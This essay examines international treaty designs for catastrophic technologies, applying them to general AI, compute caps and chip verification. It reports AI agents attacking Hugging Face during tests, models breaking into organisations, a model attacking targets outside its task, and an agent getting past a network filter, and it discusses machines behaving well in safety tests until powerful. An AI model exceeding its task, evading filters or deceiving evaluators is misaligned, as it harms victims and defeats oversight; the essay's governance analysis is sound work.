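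Trade law is another obstacle. Wilson suggested that states could negotiate exceptions to World Trade Organization (WTO) rules as part of his treaty, but he did not consider using them against states that refuse to join. A treaty cannot take away the trade rights of a state outside it, so an outsider that belonged to the WTO could still bring a complaint there. Treaty members would need the WTO's agreement. In 2003 the WTO waived its rules so that members of the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to stop rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds, could refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme.

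WTO rules also contain standing exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources, but a country has to apply such measures fairly. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporters and not with others. The United States then changed how it applied the ban, and the judges accepted it in 2001. Members of a technology treaty should therefore offer every outsider the same terms before they restrict trade with it.

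### Rules that do not need every state's consent

A state outside a treaty can still choose to bear the losses from a trade ban. The Security Council can remove that choice, because its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every UN member. It used this power in 2004 in Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw the making, possession and transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups, secure related materials and control their export. A committee reviews what governments have done. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law article, lists the resolution among the most important treaties and other binding rules on biosecurity. None of them explicitly mentions synthetic biology, but lawyers generally apply such rules regardless of the technology used.

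The Security Council can also act quickly. President Bush called for the measure that became Resolution 1540 at the UN in September 2003, and the council adopted it the following April. But only 15 governments sit on the council, and India objected during the debate that the council was taking on the powers of a legislature. A permanent member would veto any limit on research that it wanted to do itself. The council is therefore better suited to imposing duties that the major powers already accept, such as registering dangerous laboratories, than to imposing the bans that Wilson's experts might order.

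Fidler (2004), in *International Law and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, argued that arms control treaties were no longer adequate as the main response to weapons of mass destruction, partly because terrorist groups might now obtain them. These treaties mostly bind states. He cited the law professor Barry Kellman, who thought bioterrorism did not lend itself to arms control and proposed an approach based on international criminal law.

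The Harvard Sussex Program, directed by Meselson and the British researcher Julian Perry Robinson, had already drafted a convention to make offences involving chemical and biological weapons international crimes. According to Meselson, the draft would make it an offence to order, direct or knowingly give substantial help to the development, production, acquisition or use of these weapons. It would apply to heads of state, officials and commercial suppliers as well as to terrorists.

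The draft relies on national courts, as existing treaties on hijacking, hostage taking and torture do, and does not include an international court. A suspect of any nationality found in a member state would face prosecution there or extradition, wherever the offence took place and even if the suspect's own government had not joined. A scientist who made weapons for a government outside the convention might be safe at home, but could not safely attend a conference or retire in a member state.

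The torture convention, which works similarly, has produced results slowly. Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad, fled to Senegal in 1990. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal had to prosecute him if it did not extradite him, and a special court there convicted him in 2016. The threat of a trial 26 years later could worry a young biologist with a career to protect, even if it may not deter a dictator.

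States never adopted the Harvard Sussex draft. Like the BWC, it would miss the accidents that worried Wilson, because it would punish only work on weapons. A drafter could add an offence of knowingly running an unregistered high-risk laboratory, whatever the purpose of its research.

### Evidence on whether treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the statistical research on what treaties achieve. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. About 82 of them reported their results in enough detail to combine, according to one of the researchers in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*. The analysis covered 53 treaties. Steven Hoffman had also led the study of the tobacco convention.

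*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced the results states had intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Of four features compared in the treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed likely to improve results. The other three were complaint procedures, oversight and transparency.

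This evidence favours trade bans over Abbott's steering, which relies heavily on transparency and peer pressure, but it is not conclusive. States may agree to sanctions mainly in treaties that they already intend to keep, in which case the sanctions would seem more effective than they are. The team also put very different outcomes, from child labour to migration, on one statistical scale, so it is hard to tell how much difference enforcement would make to any particular treaty. And an average for environmental treaties is a poor guide to the Montreal Protocol, which did unusually well.

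Expulsion would be a poor penalty in a treaty on catastrophic risks. A country expelled from a treaty on engineered viruses would no longer be subject to inspections, whereas one expelled from a trade agreement loses access to markets. Members would do better to suspend the offending country's vote or its access to shared equipment while keeping its treaty duties in force.

Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text to satisfy more governments. Treaties from economic bodies such as the OECD and the WTO had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. Wilson wanted a treaty for all states, but it might be better for the countries with the most dangerous laboratories to agree on strict rules first and then use trade restrictions to bring in the rest. The countries left out of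 the talks would resent this, and the offer would probably have to include a fund like the ozone treaty's.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results of any treaty in the review, with researchers linking it to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards because they face few consequences for breaking them. A technology treaty could attract similar governments if signing gave them access to foreign equipment and expertise. Suppliers should therefore deliver nothing to a new member until inspectors have visited its laboratories.

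## Applying the pre-2015 designs to general AI

Hughes and Wilson both wanted international law to cover machines as intelligent as people, but they designed their rules mainly for viruses and nanotechnology. Applying Wilson's treaty to a real company, first in 2013, when he published it, and then in 2026, can help show whether those rules would work on AI.

### What the proposals said about AI

Wilson based his account of the danger on the work of Ray Kurzweil, the Singularity Institute and the institute's researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their central idea is that a machine more intelligent than any human could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Wilson reports Kurzweil's forecast that computers would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and that the explosion would come by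 2045. He also cites an opposing view from the biologist Denis Bray, who thought the body's chemistry far superior to any programmed machine.

Wilson lists several ways AI could go wrong. Some developers might ignore safety principles, computers that manage nuclear weapons or transport might fail, and intelligent machines might compete with humans for scarce resources. He also warns of a "mechanical failure", citing Yudkowsky, who called it a technical failure. Yudkowsky meant that a program can run perfectly and still do something its designers didn't intend. The difference matters to regulators because an inspection that finds every part in working order doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

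Wilson compares the control of AI to the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, which Iran said was for energy and most other governments believed was for weapons. The comparison fits in one respect, since a useful AI system and a dangerous one may look the same from outside. But inspectors in Iran could weigh the country's low-enriched uranium, which the 2015 nuclear agreement limited to 300 kilograms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) counts that agreement among those that were not formal treaties, so Iran is also a precedent for a much less formal arrangement than Wilson proposed.

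The only duty he proposed specifically for AI is to include an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system that directly or indirectly controls weapons. His other rules would apply to AI only because they apply to all three technologies.

Abbott's list of emerging technologies includes robotics, information technology and applied cognitive science, but not general AI. States could still have added a protocol on it, because he meant his framework to cover inventions not yet known.

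Hughes argued that even a slight chance of a takeover by intelligent machines deserved attention, because the catastrophe would be so large. One of his reasons was that a mind might emerge spontaneously from the internet, since the computers connected to it had together reached the complexity of a human brain. This reason is weak because he did not show that complexity is enough to produce a mind.

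His ideas about regulation hold up better. He recognised that the idea of a "facility" makes no sense for AI research, so monitoring would have to extend across the world's computer networks. He suggested that the public and private groups that already fight computer viruses could work with police and military cyber units to watch for machines acting on their own. He also wanted failsafes, because he expected programming morality into a learning machine to be about as reliable as teaching morality to people.

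### Shulman's comparison with nuclear weapons

The closest early study of arms control for general AI came from outside law. Some writers had called for regulation to slow AI down. Others had replied that regulation would fail, as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had, because countries would compete to attract the research. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009), by Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, examined how controlling AI differs from controlling nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison and concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI but would find it harder.

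The gain is larger because merely developing general AI endangers everyone, either through an accident or by giving one state military dominance. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the later ones could still deter the earlier ones. If AI greatly accelerated research, however, a state with a lead of only months might have technology several generations more advanced, enough to disarm a nuclear rival.

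AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because a bomb needs rare materials and large specialised equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Shulman and Armstrong thought verification would require "incredibly intrusive" monitoring of researchers and computers. The law professor John McGinnis also argued in 2010 that nobody could verify a ban on AI research. Shulman and Armstrong added that a state that secretly produced an intelligence explosion might withstand any later sanctions. Wilson's fines and liability apply only after a violation, so they might fail against such a state.

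Their description of the equipment is now partly out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest data center has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A government would struggle to hide a building like that. But their description still largely fits running a finished system, which takes far less equipment than training it.

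Shulman and Armstrong also doubted that leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a global catastrophe, and thought history offered little evidence either way. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hughes says they had proved this impossible by the time of the test. According to Shulman and Armstrong, the early calculations were informal, and the formal analysis came only after the tests. If Shulman and Armstrong are right, the episode supports Wilson's demand for a compulsory independent assessment.

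They suggested that early AI systems might solve the enforcement problem, because a power that gained a decisive lead could enforce safety rules on everyone else. Safety would then depend on trusting the winner of the race rather than on a treaty. In the same abstract, they warned that a national monopoly on AI could become a permanent totalitarian state.

Shulman later contributed to *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of such a race. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says on a page about his work that each team in the model has a reason to skimp on precautions to finish first, and that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger.

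A simplified version with two teams shows why hostility matters. Suppose full precautions would delay a team by 100 days and remove all risk of disaster, while half the precautions would delay it by 50 days and leave a 50 percent risk. The leading team is 20 days ahead, and both teams know it. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The table shows the most precaution the leader can take without giving its rival a reason to take fewer precautions and overtake it.

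| Value to a team of its rival's safe victory | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% |

In the middle row, the rival could win only by cutting its precautions to just under 20 percent, which would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the rival has no reason to cheat. If the leader took more precautions, the rival would gain by cheating.

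Sharing the benefits of AI would therefore reduce the risk without inspections, because teams would care less about losing the race. Shulman and Armstrong recommended such sharing, but Wilson's treaty does not provide for it. *Racing to the Precipice* also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's progress. This is a problem for Wilson's rule that laboratories must give notice of planned work. If the notices became public, a team that learned it was narrowly behind would have a reason to drop its precautions, so the notices should go to inspectors in confidence.

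### A general AI project in 2013

In 2013, the London company DeepMind was one of the few firms openly trying to build general AI. That December it published a paper on a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the images on the screen and beat an expert human player at three of them.

Wilson's proposed treaty listed AI, so nobody would have needed to vote to add it. But Wilson defined AI as the science of making machines do tasks that humans "can do or try to do". That covers spam filters and chess programs, so the experts would first have had to decide which projects mattered.

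They would then have asked whether the available data gave reasonable grounds for concern. They had a good deal of data about computers. Kurzweil's curve showed that the computing power $1,000 could buy had doubled about every two years. Wilson also cites a study that found a human brain's processing power equal to that of all the world's general-purpose computers in 2007. These figures might help predict when a machine could match a brain, but not whether it would harm anyone.

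The case that general AI would be dangerous rested on argument. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote that human-level AI might arrive this century and lead fairly quickly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Shulman and Armstrong cited the further argument that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself. Such a machine might behave well in safety tests while weak and cause harm once powerful.

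The argument describes a coherent route to disaster, which is what Germany's constitutional court had asked of people who warned about the collider. The evidence against it is also weaker than the cosmic-ray evidence against the collider warnings. So the experts could reasonably have found grounds for concern about a future kind of machine. They would have had much more trouble explaining what DeepMind should do about it, since DeepMind's program could only play video games.

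| Clause | Effect on DeepMind in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Registration | None, unless the experts could define a threshold of danger for AI research |
| Training | Staff would have had to learn about catastrophic risks from AI |
| Publication review | None, because the paper contained nothing dangerous |
| Failsafe | None, because the company had no superintelligent system and controlled no weapons |
| Court | A citizen could have sued, but the company would almost certainly have won |

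The training rule would have been cheap, and it was the only one with an immediate effect. Registration would have been difficult because no equipment distinguished an important project from an ordinary one. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto set off the boom in neural networks with an image-recognition program they trained in about six days on two gaming graphics cards. A threshold low enough to include their project would have covered a large share of the world's computer science departments. A rule based on a company's aims would have been easy to avoid, because the company could stop stating them.

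The publication rule would also have failed, though less obviously. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and presented it mainly as a better way to translate text. A review body would have had no reason to remove anything from the paper, and by the time anyone could identify a hazard, developers around the world were using the design.

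### A leading developer in late 2026

By late 2026 the experts could begin with the developers' own reports. OpenAI's internal rules, its Preparedness Framework, rate how dangerous a model's abilities are. In February, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI 2026). *Path to Astra*, published in September, named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level. Anthropic (2026) reports in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

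These ratings do not exactly match Wilson's definitions. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework counted thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as severe harm. That could fall short of a global catastrophe as Bostrom and Ćirković define it. A "Critical" rating therefore gives the experts a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that a system meets Wilson's definitions. Each company also rates its own products, which creates the same conflict of interest that Wilson saw at CERN.

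Their best evidence would be incidents during tests. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

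The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulations, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These tests show that evaluators can safely measure at least one step on the way to a disaster, although Wilson thought catastrophic risks almost untestable. But a model may misbehave more or less often in a simulation than in ordinary use, and a break-in at a software company is far from a global catastrophe.

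The experts could reasonably find grounds for concern about tests that run many capable agents with any possible route to the internet. OpenAI could reply that METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, but agents that break into a company for a trivial reason might do worse for a more important one. OpenAI could also reply that the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, but filters on a public product do not protect anyone from a test that takes place before release.

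OpenAI acted on its own. According to *Path to Astra*, it paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report. The company then announced a wider pause. Wilson's treaty would have let the experts decide when training could resume, which might have delayed the restart.

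The experts would also have had to work quickly. Less than seven months passed between the first OpenAI model treated as "High" in cybersecurity and the first at the "Critical" level. If the experts had reviewed AI systems every January and July, the more frequent of Wilson's two schedules for dangerous DNA sequences, they would have first considered Astra four months after its release.

### Rules that assume a laboratory

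Registration would work much better in 2026 than in 2013, because only a few companies train the most powerful AI systems and they use enormous data centres. Their work also leaves records that inspectors could read, such as the agents' messages, whereas a laboratory that destroyed a virus might leave nothing to find. A duty to announce hazardous tests would have let an outsider check the test environment before the agents started.

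Wilson's cap on the number of laboratories would help much less, because one company can run thousands of copies of the same system. The agents that METR studied all came from a single developer, so they would have counted as one laboratory under the cap. For AI, a limit would have to apply to the number of copies in a test or the computing power they use.

His security rules also address a different problem. He wanted "advanced firewalls" on some laboratories' computers to prevent theft and break-ins, but preventing more incidents like these would require barriers that stop AI agents from getting out. His rule that the most dangerous viruses must stay in laboratories with the highest level of containment is closer to what is needed, but he did not extend it to software.

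Theft of an AI system would be harder to correct than an escape during a test. The trained part of the system is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at one byte each would fit on a one-terabyte drive, which costs less than many phones. A regulator can order a laboratory to destroy a virus, but it cannot recover every copy of a stolen file. Some companies also publish their weights, and a registration rule aimed at dangerous laboratories would miss everyone who downloads them.

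Wilson's publication rule would not stop the release of a dangerous AI model's weights, because it only requires scientists to redact sensitive details. A reviewer can remove a list of mutations from a virus paper, but cannot remove only the dangerous abilities from a file of weights. For AI, the review body would need the power to block publication completely, which Wilson deliberately withheld.

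The evidence for the training rule is stronger than it was in 2013. Anthropic blamed its break-ins partly on misconfigured tests, a mistake that better-trained staff might have caught. But Wilson assumed that scientists do the research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research work in August, under human supervision. The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make it. A code of conduct can set penalties for a scientist who conceals a danger, but it can hold a person responsible for what Claude does only if it names one.

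The failsafe rule would not have covered any of the 2026 incidents, because it applies only to superintelligent AI that controls weapons. A drafter should extend it to any system that can break into well-defended computers, since such a system might gain control of weapons nobody gave it.

Even a wider rule would depend on someone noticing the problem in time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week too late for a failsafe to stop it. Hughes's proposal to monitor computer networks is more useful here than a register of laboratories, because the victim reported the attack before the developer knew it was responsible. The treaty could oblige companies that suffer such attacks to report them to the experts at once.

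Wilson wanted an approved failsafe, so someone would have to test it, which would be harder with more capable systems. If Shulman and Armstrong are right that a machine might behave well until it became powerful, passing the test would not prove that the failsafe would work later.

Wilson's court would matter less than he expected for harm that has already happened. A company that AI agents have broken into can show an actual injury, which the collider's opponents could not, and ordinary courts can hear its claim. The special court would still be useful to people who feared the next model. If the experts had selected the activity, the developer would have to show that the activity posed no unacceptable risk, and its own "Critical" rating would be evidence against it. Developers would then have a reason to rate their models lower, so independent evaluators should do the rating.

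## How later AI treaty drafts compare

Wilson wrote his rules with laboratories in mind, so they fit AI badly. Since 2023, several groups have drafted international agreements that cover only AI. Most focus on the computers that developers use to train AI systems, which are easier to find and count than ideas.

### The drafts since 2023

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a 14-article treaty that would limit the computation ("compute") used to train an AI system. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Parties would ban any system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate systems above 10²¹.

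Miotti borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a 2023 blueprint for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. In *Taking control* (2023), he and Akash Wasil proposed that the United States and Britain cap computing at home first. The first country to do so would then draft a treaty for other countries. Most of the major AI powers were meant to sign it within a year of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, but they did not.

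ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti leads, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. It is a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years while governments set up institutions that could manage it.

Other proposals followed Abbott's approach, including the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, also published in 2024. It covers sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks, and making decisions about it that the world will accept as legitimate. In it, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues outline a Protocol on AI Safety to help governments work together against severe risks to public safety.

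*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) proposes a hybrid framework convention that would have a wide scope but include specific duties from the start on matters where states already agree. The tobacco convention worked in much the same way.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals since 2023 and adds its own. Under its proposal, government AI safety institutes would oversee mandatory audits of projects above a computing threshold.

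The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to the advance of general AI, for decades if necessary. It includes the full text of each article and notes on the older treaties used as models.

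The table compares the two drafts that ban large training runs with the early proposals. For Howard, it uses his total ban on nanotechnology, which is closer to those two drafts than his milder draft is.

| | Howard's ban (2002) | Abbott (2011) | Wilson (2013) | Miotti (2023) | Scher and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers restrictions | Any nanotechnology | States agree on a protocol | Experts find reasonable grounds for concern | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or human-level AI | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or restricted research |
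| Form | Prohibition | Framework convention | One treaty for three technologies | Prohibition, with an agency to follow | Prohibition, possibly reached in stages |
| Who decides | A new prohibition organisation | The parties | Body of experts, whom states can outvote | Yearly conference, later the agency | The United States and China, with a technical body |
| Verification | Worldwide system, not yet designed | Shared information | Register of laboratories, inspections | States report their large stocks of chips | Register of chips, monitors on site, challenge inspections |
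| Violators and outsiders | Referral to the Security Council | Persuasion and technical help | Fines, liability and a court; no rule for outsiders | Reports to the Security Council | Chip embargo, sanctions, sabotage, military force |

### A number in place of a finding

Wilson's experts would have studied the evidence on each technology before restricting it. The two compute caps instead prohibit any training run above the limit, whatever the finished system can do. A company can check whether a planned run exceeds the limit before starting it, and nobody has to convince a judge that an unbuilt system is dangerous. Arms control agreements have used similar limits, as in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

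Scher and colleagues admit that their limit on training computation is a guess. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, so they set the limit below the level at which they expect danger. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about four and five times the permitted amount, and anyone can download both models. Their treaty would therefore stop a developer from using even a third as much computation as went into either one.

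Treaty drafters would rather limit what an AI system can do than how much computing power is used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training. Miotti tried to do both. Besides capping computing power, his treaty bans "human-level" AI, defined as AI that matches people "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". This ban is much harder to apply than the cap. The leading systems of 2026 arguably meet the definition, so governments would have to withdraw products that millions of people use or argue about what counts as "wide".

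Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could test whether an AI meets this definition, the parties under their draft must presume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

This improves on the Biological Weapons Convention, under which an inspector who finds a suspicious tank still has to work out what it is for. Wilson's register would have had a similar effect for virus laboratories, but it had no workable threshold for AI.

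The drafts justify their restrictions differently than Wilson did. His worst-case rule applied only where the cost was modest. Halting the advance of general AI for decades would not meet that condition, and Scher and colleagues don't claim it would. They argue from probability instead, writing that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear power station.

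If that figure is right, the expected loss is 800 million lives, and a long halt is easy to defend. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and the benefits lost to a halt could well be larger. The case for a long halt therefore depends on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which Wilson thought nobody could make.

The evidence for the estimate is thin. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. They answered on the assumption that AI can already outperform humans at every task, so they were not forecasting the effects of any system a treaty would regulate now. Expert opinion is still a better basis for action than nothing, particularly when the experts build the systems. But a government that doubts the estimate has little reason to accept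 this draft, though it might still accept Wilson's less demanding duties.

### Why chips make checking easier

In 2012, two graphics cards were enough for important AI work. Developers now train the most capable systems on thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

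*Taking control* notes that only a few data centres were powerful enough for advanced AI development in 2023, and that their hardware differs substantially from consumer hardware. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A treaty could therefore cover most of that capacity with only a few members.

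Inspectors have a meaningful quantity to check for AI chips, which they have never had for viruses. The unit is the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would submit a register of the location, type and number of chips in every such group, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Other inspectors would monitor the chip factories so that every new chip entered the system when it was made.

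Chips already in use are harder to trace, as DNA synthesisers were when Wilson proposed tracking them. Scher and colleagues would use sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and informers to find these chips. They think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

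They also calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The table applies the same rate to larger hidden groups, and its last column gives the time needed to reach 10²⁶, a hundred times the cap. Groups of chips lose some efficiency as they grow, so a cheat would need somewhat longer than the table shows.

| Hidden H100s | Chance that authorities find them | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
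|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | May be low | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably high | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | High | 3 hours | 12 days |

A government could thus break the cap in less than two weeks with a hidden data centre that the other parties might not find. But it would need years to get far beyond the cap, which would give them time to catch it. This is adequate by Nitze's standard, which requires verification to reveal a significant violation in time to respond. The cap has to be so low to allow that time. If the parties set it at the level where danger begins, a government cheating with 1,000 chips would reach that level almost at once.

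Inspectors would have to find the chips and also determine what they are doing, because running a finished AI system would remain legal while training a large new one would not. Inspectors could tell the two apart because training needs much faster connections between chips. They could require slow cables, which would let the chips run old systems but not train new ones. They could also measure power use, install cameras, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

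This would give foreign inspectors a permanent presence inside commercial data centres. Built-in locks and meters could eventually replace some inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five more years to develop. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* goes further and proposes an international organisation that would hold the bulk of the most advanced computing capacity in a few secure sites, with switches that states could use together to shut down that capacity.

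*Treaty-Following AI* addresses the intrusion problem by proposing that developers build AI agents that follow their users' instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. The idea is attractive to states that refuse inspectors, but each state would still need proof that the others had not removed the restriction. After the break-ins of 2026, governments would also want evidence that developers can make an agent reliably follow any rule.

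### Cheaper training and copied models

The main objection to counting chips is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training to the same level would take about one eightieth as many operations after four years, and the 1,000 hidden chips that needed 3.2 years in the table would need about two weeks.

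Miotti's draft of November 2023 and the one Scher and colleagues published two years later both set the cap at 10²⁴ operations. The later cap is much looser in effect, because at the estimated rate of algorithmic progress it would allow systems that would have taken about nine times as much computing in 2023.

Lowering the limits regularly would help only for a while. If the limit of 16 H100s fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. By MIRI's comparison, it would reach ordinary home computers one or two years after that. Governments would then have to monitor people's homes or give up. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and think it would be wrong.

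Existing models are also hard to control. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above the cap, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Miotti's draft bans the possession and use of any system above the cap, but this ban is unenforceable once copies are on thousands of private computers. Scher and colleagues therefore allow people to keep using old models and ban only further training above 10²³ operations. But 16 undeclared H100s could do that much training in about 73 days, so even this narrower rule depends on most people obeying it.

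A more serious weakness is that their draft controls training and assumes running existing models is fairly safe. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves. They also warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would need more invasive measures to control its use as well. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads suggests that this warning may already apply. A state that signed the unchanged draft in 2026 could halt large training runs while thousands of copies of existing systems looked for ways to make small models more effective.

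### Controlling research and researchers

Scher and colleagues propose that parties ban research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish such research. Research for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

The newer ban goes much further than Wilson's review of publications, which would have missed Google's 2017 paper on the transformer. The ban might have missed it too, since the paper was mainly about translation, which is a particular purpose. A single discovery like this can matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer saved about two years of ordinary progress.

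The draft's safeguard is better than Wilson's list for DNA synthesisers, which named what to block. Under the draft, training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list, so a new design stays out of large runs until someone has examined it. Harmless inventions would have to wait too.

Checking on researchers would be as intrusive as Shulman and Armstrong had feared. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, keep track of their jobs and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But the large AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and a government could use the checks as a pretext to watch its scientists for other reasons. Scher and colleagues reply that a company or state in control of superintelligence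 would threaten freedom far more. That may be true, but it won't reassure people who think superintelligence is a long way off.

American law would be another obstacle. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can make privately discovered nuclear information secret from the start. A ban on publishing methods for training AI would probably face the same challenge.

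Unlike Wilson's code of conduct, the draft has protections for people who report violations. Parties would have to protect them from dismissal and prosecution, cancel any contract that forbids them to speak, and offer asylum to them and their families. This is one of the most useful additions in any of the drafts, because defectors revealed more about the Soviet biological programme than inspectors did.

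### An agreement run by two governments

Wilson's body of experts would have answered to all the parties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was an earlier version of the MIRI text and closer to his plan. Its Article III gave an international agency an executive council that could decide by majority vote if it failed to reach consensus. All parties would have funded the agency on a scale based on the one the United Nations uses.

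The November 2025 version makes the United States and China the only initial members of its Executive Council, though they may admit others. The council can amend the treaty for all parties by consensus among its members. Other parties may make recommendations, which the council can ignore. Countries outside the council would have no vote on their own obligations, so they would have far less say than Wilson offered the states outside his hypothetical majority, or than the Montreal Protocol offers its members.

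Some of the everyday rules would be hard for other countries to accept. A training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. A run of that size costs about $7,000 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, so a university in Brazil would need the consent of two foreign governments for a $7,000 experiment. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology, which might reduce the burden in practice, but either the American or the Chinese government could veto the exemption.

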